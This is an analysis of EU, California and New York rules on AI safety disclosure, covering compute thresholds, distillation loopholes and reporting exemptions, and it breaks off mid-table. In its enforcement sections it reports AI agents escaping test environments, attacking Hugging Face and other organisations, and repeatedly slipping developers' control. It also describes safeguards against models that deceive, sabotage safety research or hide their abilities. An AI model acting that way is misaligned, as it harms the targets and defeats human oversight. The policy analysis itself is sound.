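A government could require a company that claims its new model adds no risk to justify that claim to a regulator instead of to the public. The European Union does this in its AI Act, whose rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. Developers of the largest models must test them for severe risks. If they follow the EU's code of practice, they send the results to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them, and publish much less. Developers of smaller models do not have to report safety results to anyone.

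### Two tiers, separated by computation

The lower tier covers every general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can competently do a wide range of tasks. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model normally counts if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or make images or video from text, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025). Training takes roughly 6 × parameters × tokens operations, so a model with one billion parameters would reach the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens, and the tier therefore includes some very small models.

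The threshold is only indicative. The law firm Freshfields notes that a speech transcription model above it does not count as general-purpose, while a versatile model below it may. The Commission's draft had set the threshold ten times lower.

Article 53 sets the duties for all these models, and Article 55 adds more for models with "systemic risk". Under Article 51, which the compliance firm Prighter reproduces, a model belongs to this upper tier if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has them. The Commission can also decide to move a model up, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Tern, the invented model that was trained with 8 × 10²⁴ operations and ranked fourth in the world at finding software flaws, would stay in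 the lower tier unless the Commission acted.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing 10²⁵ operations, or of reasonably foreseeing that it will. It can contest the classification with evidence such as benchmark results or scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size and training. The Commission must give reasons for its decision, and the upper-tier duties apply until it decides. A developer whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months, and again six months after that. The case against classification should get easier to make over time if the threshold stays the same, because a model just above it will fall further behind the most advanced models.

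The Commission counts part of the computation used in distillation toward a model's total. Suppose a flagship with 500 billion parameters generates 2 trillion tokens of training text for a cheaper model. Generating text takes roughly 2 operations per parameter per token, so this adds 2 × 10²⁴ operations to the cheaper model's total. If that model has 50 billion parameters and trains on 10 trillion tokens, its own training adds 3 × 10²⁴, which brings the total to half the threshold. The count apparently leaves out the computation used to train the flagship, so a model can be trained on the output of a systemic-risk model and still be in the lower tier.

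Under EU law, a developer's own fine-tuning never creates a new model, as the law firm Orrick explains in *EU Commission* (2025). The developer of an upper-tier model therefore keeps its duties through every change, including one like the GPT-4o update that keeps the old name. Another company that modifies the model takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training computation. Very few customers who fine-tune a model will use close to that much.

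These rules came too late for the April 2025 releases. GPT-4.1 may well have exceeded 10²⁵ operations, but developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT well before that date.

### Who receives what

The Act states duties in general terms, and the voluntary Code of Practice turns them into specific documents. Independent experts wrote the Code, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists what lower-tier developers record on a form: licensing, technical specifications, intended uses, training methods, data, and computing and energy use. The list does not include safety test results. Developers must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

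| Document | Models covered | AI Office | Firms building on the model | Public | Safety test results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model documentation | All, except free open-source models without systemic risk | On request | On request, normally within 14 days | Publication encouraged | No listed category |
| Training data summary | All | Published | Published | Published | None |
| Safety and Security Framework | Systemic risk | In full | No duty | Summary, where necessary | None required; sets out methods and thresholds |
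| Model Report | Systemic risk | In full | No duty | Summary, where necessary | All relevant results in the report, high-level results in the summary |
| Serious incident report | Systemic risk | Within 2 to 15 days | No duty | No duty | None required |

A company that builds a product on a lower-tier model can therefore find out how much energy the training used, but has no right under the Code to see the model's jailbreak scores. Open-source developers of lower-tier models have even fewer obligations. They lose this exemption if they charge for the model, and it never applies to models with systemic risk.

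### The Model Report and outside evaluators

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out ten commitments for developers of models with systemic risk. A developer must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for other risks, and the Code's examples include risks to public mental health. This range of risks is much broader than that in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from which the company removed persuasion in 2025.

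Before release, the developer writes a Model Report. It describes the model and how it differs from the developer's other models, includes the system prompt, and explains in detail why the developer considers the risks acceptable and what would make that reasoning fail. It also contains every evaluation result relevant to the risks, and explains how the developer ran and scored each test and how hard it tried to draw out the model's abilities. For each relevant evaluation, the report includes at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs, and the AI Office can ask for more.

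The samples give the report an advantage over a system card. A score can be wrong because of a mistake in the test, as some of OpenAI's health scores for GPT-6 Astra were, and someone who can read the answers is more likely to notice. The AI Office receives the report by the time the model goes on the market, with only the redactions that national security law requires. If the Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, it can accept an interim version and wait up to 15 business days for the rest.

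The company must update the report if something materially undermines its case for accepting the risk. Possible causes include further post-training, new tools, more computation at the time of use, and a change in the model's "propensities" (tendencies). If the company made the change deliberately, it must finish updating the report before releasing the changed model. This covers products like the Pro versions that OpenAI sold without a system card. The AI Office could know about unpublished tests of such a version.

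The GPT-4o update is a harder case. It changed the model's tendencies, and the chapter treats a large number of users as a possible source of risk. But the Act defines systemic risk as specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and a model can flatter users without those capabilities. The update also doesn't fit well under the chapter's definition of harmful manipulation, which concerns strategic attempts to distort the beliefs of large populations or important decision-makers. A developer could reasonably conclude that it had nothing to update, but it would still have to report a serious incident, including serious harm to someone's mental health, within 15 days of learning that its model was involved.

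The chapter also requires companies to have qualified outsiders test the model before release, in addition to their own tests. These evaluators must be financially independent of the company and outside its control. They should get enough time and suitable access, which may include a version with few safeguards. Samwald and colleagues give 20 business days as an example of enough time for most risks. Apollo Research had three days with GPT-6 Astra, though OpenAI also used other testers and the 20 days are not a strict minimum. A company that searches early and finds nobody qualified can go ahead without outside tests, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty.

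After release, the company gives outside evaluators free access to its most capable version, to the model's reasoning where available, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The company cannot retaliate against them for publishing their findings if they follow certain rules, and it normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days. The public could learn more from these findings than from a company's own summary, because the evaluators decide what to publish.

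The company's duty to publish is much weaker. It must release a summary of the Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks", and can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards. This condition could be read as nearly always requiring a summary, because outside researchers can use it to find mistakes, or as rarely requiring one, because the AI Office already has the full report. The chapter leaves both readings open, and the company is the first to decide whether a summary is necessary.

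### "Similarly safe or safer"

Much of this is not required for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The rule is a more careful version of OpenAI's argument that GPT-4.1 did not surpass o3. It applies to each risk separately, so a model can qualify for the exemption for biological risks but not for cyberattacks.

The company first needs a "safe reference model", which must meet three conditions:

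- It went on the market before the chapter's publication, or it has been through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has its Model Report.
- The company knows enough about its design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. The chapter assumes this for the company's own models. For anyone else's, the company needs all the information required for a full assessment, including the parameters.
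- There are no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

The new model then has to pass three tests against the reference model:

- After identifying the risks, the company does not reasonably foresee any materially different way in which the harm could come about.
- The new model's scores on relevant, up-to-date "light-weight benchmarks" are all lower or equal, within a negligible margin of error. The company may disregard a minor increase in ability that does not materially increase the risk.
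- The company knows of no difference in design, abilities, tendencies, access to tools or safeguards that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to expect one.

The company must leave a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement errors and gaps in its knowledge. If the reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

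This is stricter than saying that a model is "not frontier" because it is not among the most capable. A company usually cannot rely on a rival's stronger model, because it does not have that model's parameters. It has to run at least some tests on the new model and consider behaviour and safeguards as well as ability. The argument about GPT-4.1 was weakest on behaviour and safeguards. GPT-6 Sol, for example, was less capable than Astra overall, but biology jailbreaks worked on it more often, so it might fail the third test for biology unless OpenAI's other safeguards made up the difference.

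If a model meets the conditions, the company does not have to hire outside evaluators before release, give them free access afterwards, or update the Model Report every six months, as it otherwise must for its most capable models. It also does not have to publish a summary. It must still write a Model Report, including a justification of how the model met each condition, and send it to the AI Office.

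Suppose Plover, the invented cheap model from earlier, used 2 × 10²⁵ operations. It would probably qualify because it is weaker than the flagship at repairing software, runs behind the same filters, and does no better on any other relevant test. The AI Office would then receive its results and the company's reasoning, but the public might receive nothing, and no outsider would have to test it. If the company let customers fine-tune Plover but not the flagship, Plover could fail the third condition, because fine-tuning can remove safeguards.

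The wording has some weak points. A model released before July 2025 can serve as a reference without ever having had the full assessment. The third test covers only "known" differences, which gives a company less reason to look for them. The chapter also seems to let a model that qualified this way become the reference for the next one. If each model were 2% more capable than the last, and the company treated every step as minor, the tenth would be about 22% more capable than the original (1.02¹⁰). The AI Office would see each justification and could object, but outsiders would have no way to notice the increase.

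The six-month exemption applies only if a model is similarly safe or safer for *each* identified risk, but the exemption from publishing a summary does not repeat those words. A company might therefore claim that qualifying for one risk was enough. That would be a poor reading, since companies are asked to interpret the chapter in light of its purpose, but the drafters could have ruled it out with a few more words.

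### Who signed

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code would hold back innovation and that the EU's approach to AI was mistaken, according to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are not on the list.

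Companies that do not sign must still comply with the Act and show that they do in some other way. They will probably face closer scrutiny from the AI Office, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. Signing is not conclusive proof of compliance either. A company with no systemic-risk models can volunteer for the safety chapter and choose which of its models to put under it, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. A developer like Tern's could therefore report its results this way but would not have to.

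### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models itself, and restrict or recall them. Fines for inadequate safety measures can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August and describes two sets of requests. In one, the AI Office asked developers of advanced models about safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had not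 published summaries of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the AI Office. Because the Act requires these summaries to be public, anyone could see that they were missing.

On 6 November, the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their agents had escaped test environments and attacked other organisations. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists that the companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She also said that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices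 and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor.

It is unclear how far the Act covers models still in testing. Some lawyers think it does not apply to these incidents, because it generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. No court seems to have ruled on this, and the Commission does not appear to have found a breach or fined anyone by the start of December.

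The Commission is also trying to rely less on what companies tell it. In September it was building secure environments to test advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Mätzler notes that the AI Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing.

The Commission has been less decisive about the threshold. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported in April that tens of models would soon pass 10²⁵ operations and that the Commission had not committed to an update, despite calls from experts and governments. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note that prioritised a review of the threshold for the year but postponed work on the criteria for systemic risk. Raising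 the threshold would let the AI Office concentrate on fewer models, but any model that dropped out of the upper tier would no longer need a Model Report. A company with a capable model trained with relatively little compute would gain most, unless the Commission became more willing to designate models by capability.

### Is telling the regulator enough?

Some information is better sent to a regulator than published. The details of a biology test could help an attacker, and a company may be more candid about its doubts in a confidential report. The AI Office can also demand information that no company would put in a system card, such as plans for the next six months. The lower tier places a relatively light burden on a small developer with a harmless model.

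The system depends heavily on the AI Office having the staff and skill to find mistakes in long technical reports, and also on companies telling the truth. Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders in which three civil society groups, supported by researchers including Stuart Russell, argued that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. The signatories want the EU to be able to check claims about computation and test results. Virkkunen's admission that she learned of some incidents from the press supports their case, since even a regulator with a right to reports can miss things that outsiders notice.

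Confidential reports also don't help customers, because a business deciding whether to switch models can't get the results from the AI Office. Outside testers and users, not a regulator, exposed the problems with GPT-4.1 and the GPT-4o update.

The EU could fix part of this with little extra work for companies. A company that treats a model as "similarly safe or safer" already has to write down why, and it could publish a shortened version, much as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Luna's biology results. Protecting secrets is a weak objection, because the chapter already lets companies remove them from summaries for flagship models.

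The lower tier would need a different change, because its developers may have no results to publish. The documentation form could include a field for which safety tests the developer ran and what it found, with "none" as an acceptable answer. Tern's customers would then at least know whether anyone had tested its hacking ability, and the Commission would have a reason to look more closely if nobody had.

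## California's law and the models it leaves out

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect the following January. The law requires developers to publish safety information about frontier models, whereas the European Union has developers send most such information to a regulator. But California's compute threshold, 10²⁶ operations, is ten times the EU's, and a developer whose models are all below it has no obligations under the law.

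### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 53 was state senator Scott Wiener's second attempt. His first, SB 1047, passed the legislature in 2024. It would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train, and required safety testing of some models before release. The California Legislature's *SB 1047* would also have created a Board of Frontier Models to approve yearly regulations updating which models the law covered. OpenAI and other large companies opposed the bill, and Newsom vetoed it. He said regulation "needs to keep pace with the technology itself", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53*, an analysis of the later bill. He also objected that a bill aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. Yet SB 53, which he signed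 a year later, has the same compute threshold. In September 2026, after a series of incidents with AI agents, he ordered state agencies to draw up new safety plans that revived parts of the vetoed bill, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

Wiener's second bill focused on transparency, and legislators narrowed it further to satisfy opponents. A later analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists the changes. Legislators dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They raised the revenue threshold for the heavier duties from $100 million to $500 million. They also removed foundation models below the compute threshold from the bill, so excluding weaker models was a deliberate concession. The bill's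 sponsors included Secure AI Project, whose co-founder Thomas Woodside had criticised OpenAI over GPT-4.1. Anthropic supported the bill, and several technology trade groups opposed it or demanded amendments.

### What developers must publish

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the full text of the law, which defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A foundation model learns from broad data, is designed for general output and can adapt to a wide range of tasks, so a specialised program for designing proteins would probably fall outside the law however much computation it used.

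A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or started training a frontier model. It counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

| Rule | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts with each model: website, contact method, release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions | Yes | Yes |
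| Publish summaries of catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators | No | Yes |
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | No | Yes |
| Send the state confidential summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes, normally every three months |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Yes, within 15 days | Yes, within 15 days |
| Make no misleading statements | About catastrophic risk | About catastrophic risk and compliance with the framework |
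| Civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation | Not mentioned | Yes |

A large developer must publish its test results, but it must run only the tests that its own framework requires. The law requires the framework to describe how the company sets and assesses capability thresholds, but does not prescribe any particular test. The company must also disclose how far it involved third-party evaluators. If its framework did not promise outside testing, it could lawfully report that it involved none.

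The public would learn almost nothing about safety under the rules for smaller frontier developers. A laboratory could raise billions of dollars and train one of the world's most capable models. Until its revenue passed $500 million, it would only have to publish basic facts, such as a release date and a list of languages, and no test results. It is also unclear what would happen if the laboratory published nothing, since the penalty clause names only large developers.

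A company must publish the transparency report before or when it deploys the model, and a system card can serve as the report. Deployment means making the model available to a third party, so access through an API counts. A report published weeks after release, like Google's on Gemini 2.5 Pro, would be too late for a model above the threshold. But the law makes an exception for access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model, and a company might try to stretch it to cover a public release that it calls experimental.

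The risk assessments cover only "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading control, or committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or extortion without meaningful human supervision. Read literally, this excludes an attack on a power grid by a criminal who uses a model but directs it throughout. It clearly excludes the flattery and encouragement of delusions seen in GPT-4o. A company could comply with SB 53 without publishing a model's error rates or mental health scores.

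Companies can redact their documents to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted original for five years. Readers can usually tell that something is missing, and investigators can ask for the original.

The ban on misleading statements exempts those made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. It also applies only to claims about frontier models, so a company that falsely claimed to have run biology tests on a smaller model would not break this rule, though it might break consumer protection law.

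### Which models fall outside

The legislature explained its choice in the law's opening findings. In finding (k), it described a need to warn the public about risks from "the very most advanced" systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". In finding (n), it acknowledged that models that come from smaller companies or are behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

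The concern about small companies in finding (k) does not justify the whole exemption. Plover, the hypothetical cheap model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations, comes from one of the world's richest AI companies. That company already has a safety framework and people to run the tests, but it would not have to report on Plover. OpenAI may well have been in the same position with GPT-4.1, whose training compute is not public.

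The future that finding (n) describes may be close. GPT-6.1 Terra, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, has already reached the company's Critical threshold for hacking. OpenAI may have trained Terra with more than 10²⁶ operations, in which case the law covers it. But if another developer matched Terra's hacking ability using fewer operations than that, SB 53 would not require it to publish anything.

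The law encourages, but does not require, frontier developers to report critical safety incidents involving their other models. This encouragement does not extend to companies that have never trained a frontier model. The definition of an incident is also narrow, because three of its four categories require actual harm, such as death or injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

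OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 without triggering the disclosure rules in California's SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, which cited Politico. OpenAI itself revealed the attack, and in August it asked California to extend the law to frontier models in training or evaluation. It had not supported the law until after Newsom signed it.

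Even a model above the threshold does not need a new report after every change. Developers must report on a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one, and each large developer explains in its framework how it decides when a change is substantial. If a company counted only gains in dangerous capabilities, an update like the one to GPT-4o in April 2025 would not count as substantial. Smaller frontier developers do not have to write a framework, so the law provides no method for them to decide.

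The threshold also excludes the computation used to run a model after training. SB 53 had been in force for two months when OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro without a system card. If Pro ran on the same trained model as GPT-5.4 Thinking, which had a card, OpenAI could argue that Pro was neither new nor substantially modified. The extra computation Pro uses when answering may have made it better at dangerous tasks, but under this law that matters only if OpenAI's framework treats it as a substantial change.

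### Counting the operations: an example

Suppose a large developer trains a base model called Heron with 7 × 10²⁵ operations. If the developer released Heron then, it would not have to publish a report. Instead, it uses another 4 × 10²⁵ operations on reinforcement learning, which brings the total to 1.1 × 10²⁶. Heron is now a frontier model, so the developer must publish a report when releasing it. A law that counted only the first training run would not have covered Heron, so including post-training is a strength of the definition.

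Next, the developer trains a cheaper model, Wren, from scratch on text that Heron generated. This takes 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold. If Heron's training also counts, Wren's total is 1.3 × 10²⁶ and the law covers it. If not, the law doesn't cover Wren, even if its abilities closely match Heron's.

The text does not settle which total is right. The count includes changes that a developer "applies to a preceding foundation model", but Wren has its own parameters and its own original training run, so it is not an altered version of Heron. The more natural reading therefore leaves it out. California's law, unlike New York's, has no clause on distillation.

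*California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them* (Curl, 2025) argues that California may need to count the teacher model's computation toward a distilled model's total. Otherwise, a developer could train a large model such as Heron, distil it into a smaller one such as Wren, and release only Wren. The state would then receive confidential summaries of the risks from using Heron inside the company, but the public would learn nothing about Wren's safety test results.

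Finally, the developer fine-tunes Heron on a few thousand questions about tax, using very little computation. Heron's computation counts toward this version's total, so it is also a frontier model, but it needs a report only if it is new or substantially modified. Most people would accept that a model fine-tuned for tax questions doesn't need one, but the answer would be less obvious if the fine-tuning had removed Heron's refusals. GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses far fewer high-risk requests than GPT-5.6 Sol, yet OpenAI put both in the same risk category.

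| Model | Operations that count | Frontier model in California? | Report due on release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heron before reinforcement learning | 7 × 10²⁵ | No | No |
| Heron after reinforcement learning | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |
| Wren, if only its own training counts | 2 × 10²⁵ | No | No |
| Wren, if Heron's training counts too | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |
| Heron fine-tuned on tax questions | Slightly over 1.1 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Only if new or substantially modified |

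Counting computation is even harder when one company fine-tunes another's model. Curl thought the law seemed to include the computation used by the original developer. On that reading, Airbnb, which heavily uses Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models, might technically become a frontier developer by fine-tuning one for customer service. Alibaba had not disclosed how much computation it used to train Qwen, so neither Airbnb nor the state could work out the total.

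If the first company's computation does not count, firms such as Cursor and Harvey could fine-tune powerful open-weight models and release them with little oversight. The law's definition of a frontier developer gives this reading some support, because it refers to the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use". Curl proposed counting all the computation but limiting the law to companies with a substantial AI development business. That would exempt Airbnb, but the state would have to define "substantial".

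### How good a measure is computation?

Training computation has practical advantages as a legal threshold. A developer can estimate it before training starts and doesn't have to run a safety test to find out whether the law applies. Models trained with more computation also tend to be more capable. The Assembly committee observed that the models people regard as frontier are generally those that take the most computation to train.

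The committee itself listed R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, among modern frontier models, but R1 falls far short of California's compute threshold. DeepSeek reported that R1's base model uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, that training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or 3% of the threshold. Even a generous allowance for post-training would leave R1 far below it.

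OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-5, may also have fallen outside the law's definition of a frontier model. In September 2025, the month Newsom signed SB 53, Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 had used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was more capable. Epoch attributed this to OpenAI's focus on post-training a smaller base model. Epoch's list from June of that year put GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10²⁵ operations. If both estimates are right, GPT-5 was below the law's compute threshold.

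These estimates are rough. If the true figure for GPT-4.5 were 60% higher, that model would be at about the threshold, and GPT-5 could be on either side of it. Nobody had to decide whether GPT-5 crossed the threshold, because OpenAI released the model before the law took effect and published a full system card for it. Epoch expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs with GPT-6. It is still reasonable to require a report when the total is high, but a low total is weak evidence that a model is harmless.

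A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) points out that more models may cross it as computing gets cheaper and investment continues. Some of them will be well behind the leaders. Raising the threshold would exempt those models, but it would also exempt more models that reach dangerous abilities with relatively little computing.

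The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* defends the state's decision to require disclosure rather than set technical requirements or approve models before release. It argues that disclosure leaves companies free to experiment and gives policymakers the information to write better rules later. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a report on how to implement the law, also describes the law's purpose as generating evidence about AI risks. It lists the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape how California manages those risks for years. By this reasoning, defenders of the narrow scope should recognise that the state will collect the least evidence on models behind the frontier, and so will be slow to learn when the condition in finding (n) has been met.

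Setting different thresholds for different duties could reduce that cost. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) praised the experts Newsom convened after his veto for recognising that AI policies merit different inclusion criteria. SB 53 partly follows this idea by requiring fuller reports only from developers with higher revenue, but it applies the same compute threshold to basic and fuller reports. Disclosing which safety tests a developer has already run would cost far less than running new ones, so a lower threshold for disclosure would be easy to defend. A threshold based on company size alone would remove the need to count computing operations.

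### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. The first prominent accusation under the law concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI released in February 2026 and treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had then failed to follow its framework.

*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their true abilities. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

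OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the model's system card. OpenAI reads the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had concluded from indirect tests and the judgement of its own experts that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, but admitted that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy of this kind.

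The Midas Project answered that a less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before releasing the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, one of the groups behind SB 53, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

OpenAI's interpretation may be correct, but explaining it in a system card is awkward. If the explanation materially changed the framework, the law required OpenAI to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. If it changed nothing, OpenAI has to show that the original wording already meant this. The exemption for good-faith statements would not excuse a failure to follow the framework, because it applies to misleading statements.

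No ruling or penalty seems to have followed by early December 2026. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not comment on investigations or confirm or deny that one existed. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, thought a violation would be "especially embarrassing" because the law only requires a company to choose its own safety plan, describe it honestly and follow it.

A duty to publish can help outsiders even when the documents are unclear. In this dispute, The Midas Project could compare OpenAI's published framework and system card and find an apparent contradiction. If the model had been below the threshold, OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by publishing nothing about the model.

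In November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents involving its agents. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53, so the suit is not the outcome of the Midas Project's allegation. Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and refusing to give investigators detailed information. He also says the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI told NPR that the suit appeared to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified (*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026).

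These older laws apply regardless of how much computation went into a model, so they may cover misleading claims about models that SB 53 leaves out. But Bonta sued four months after the attack, and a customer choosing a model needs the test results before anything goes wrong.

### The first review of the definitions

By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The department can only advise the legislature, although Curl described it as able to update the definition of a frontier model. An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General change the definition of a covered developer by regulation.

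The law sets out what the department must consider:

- thresholds in international standards and federal rules, with a preference for matching any federal definition that suits the law's purposes;
- the views of academics, companies, open-source developers and government bodies;
- whether developers can know before training or deployment that the law will apply to them;
- how simple it is to decide whether the law covers a model or developer;
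- whether outsiders can verify the answer.

Computation is a simple measure that a developer can calculate before training by adding up the operations in its planned run. It is hard to verify, though, because outsiders often have to estimate the total. Outsiders with access to a model can check a test of ability by repeating it, but the developer learns the result only after training.

These criteria make it hard for the department to recommend defining frontier models by ability instead of computation, even though its task is to make the definition apply to models "at the frontier". It could recommend keeping the compute threshold and adding any model that matches the covered ones on a few named tests, such as finding flaws in software. Developers just below the threshold would have to run those tests, but they would need to produce a full risk assessment only if the model did well.

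A rule like that would cover Tern, the invented model that ranked fourth in the world at finding software flaws, but probably not Plover, which its developer deliberately made weaker than the flagship. The department has to aim its definition at the frontier, so the legislature would have to extend the law to models behind it, as it anticipated in finding (n).

The California Department of Technology invited public comments until 1 June 2026 and reserved the right to publish them. It does not appear to have published a draft by early December. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the official register of reports due to the legislature, showed no filing in August.

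Newsom wants the legislature to strengthen the law in the meantime. In November he released proposals from a panel of four experts. Those summarised in CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* include mandatory testing by independent auditors, a deadline of 48 hours instead of 15 days for reporting critical incidents, and a state power to order the emergency shutdown of dangerous systems. None of the proposals CalMatters listed would change which models count as frontier.

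Saxena reported in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that Newsom's administration has drafted legislation, and that Newsom wants lawmakers to pass it before he leaves office. If they add mandatory independent testing but keep the present definition, a model just above 10²⁶ operations will need tests, while one just below may still need no report. Developers would then have a stronger reason to stay below the threshold, for example by distillation.

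## Distilled models and outside audits: the New York and Illinois laws

New York's legislature saw that a developer might use distillation to stay below a compute threshold. In June 2025 it passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, which covered some distilled models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators rewrite it. She signed the rewritten law on 27 March 2026, and it has no clause on distillation. In July 2026 Illinois required yearly outside audits, a requirement that legislators in California and New York had considered and dropped.

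### Two versions of the RAISE Act

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), in the text that Hochul signed in December, classed a model as frontier if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million in computation. A model distilled from one of these also counted if its own computation cost more than $5 million. The duties applied to "large developers", which had trained at least one frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on computation for such models.

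A large developer had to publish a protocol describing its protections and its procedure for testing whether a model could cause critical harm, such as 100 deaths. It had to keep its test results for as long as the model was in use plus five years, in enough detail for others to repeat the tests, but it did not have to publish the results.

The 2026 replacement, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, requires the largest developers to publish summaries of their results. It also copies California's definition of a frontier model almost word for word.

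| | Signed December 2025 | Signed March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
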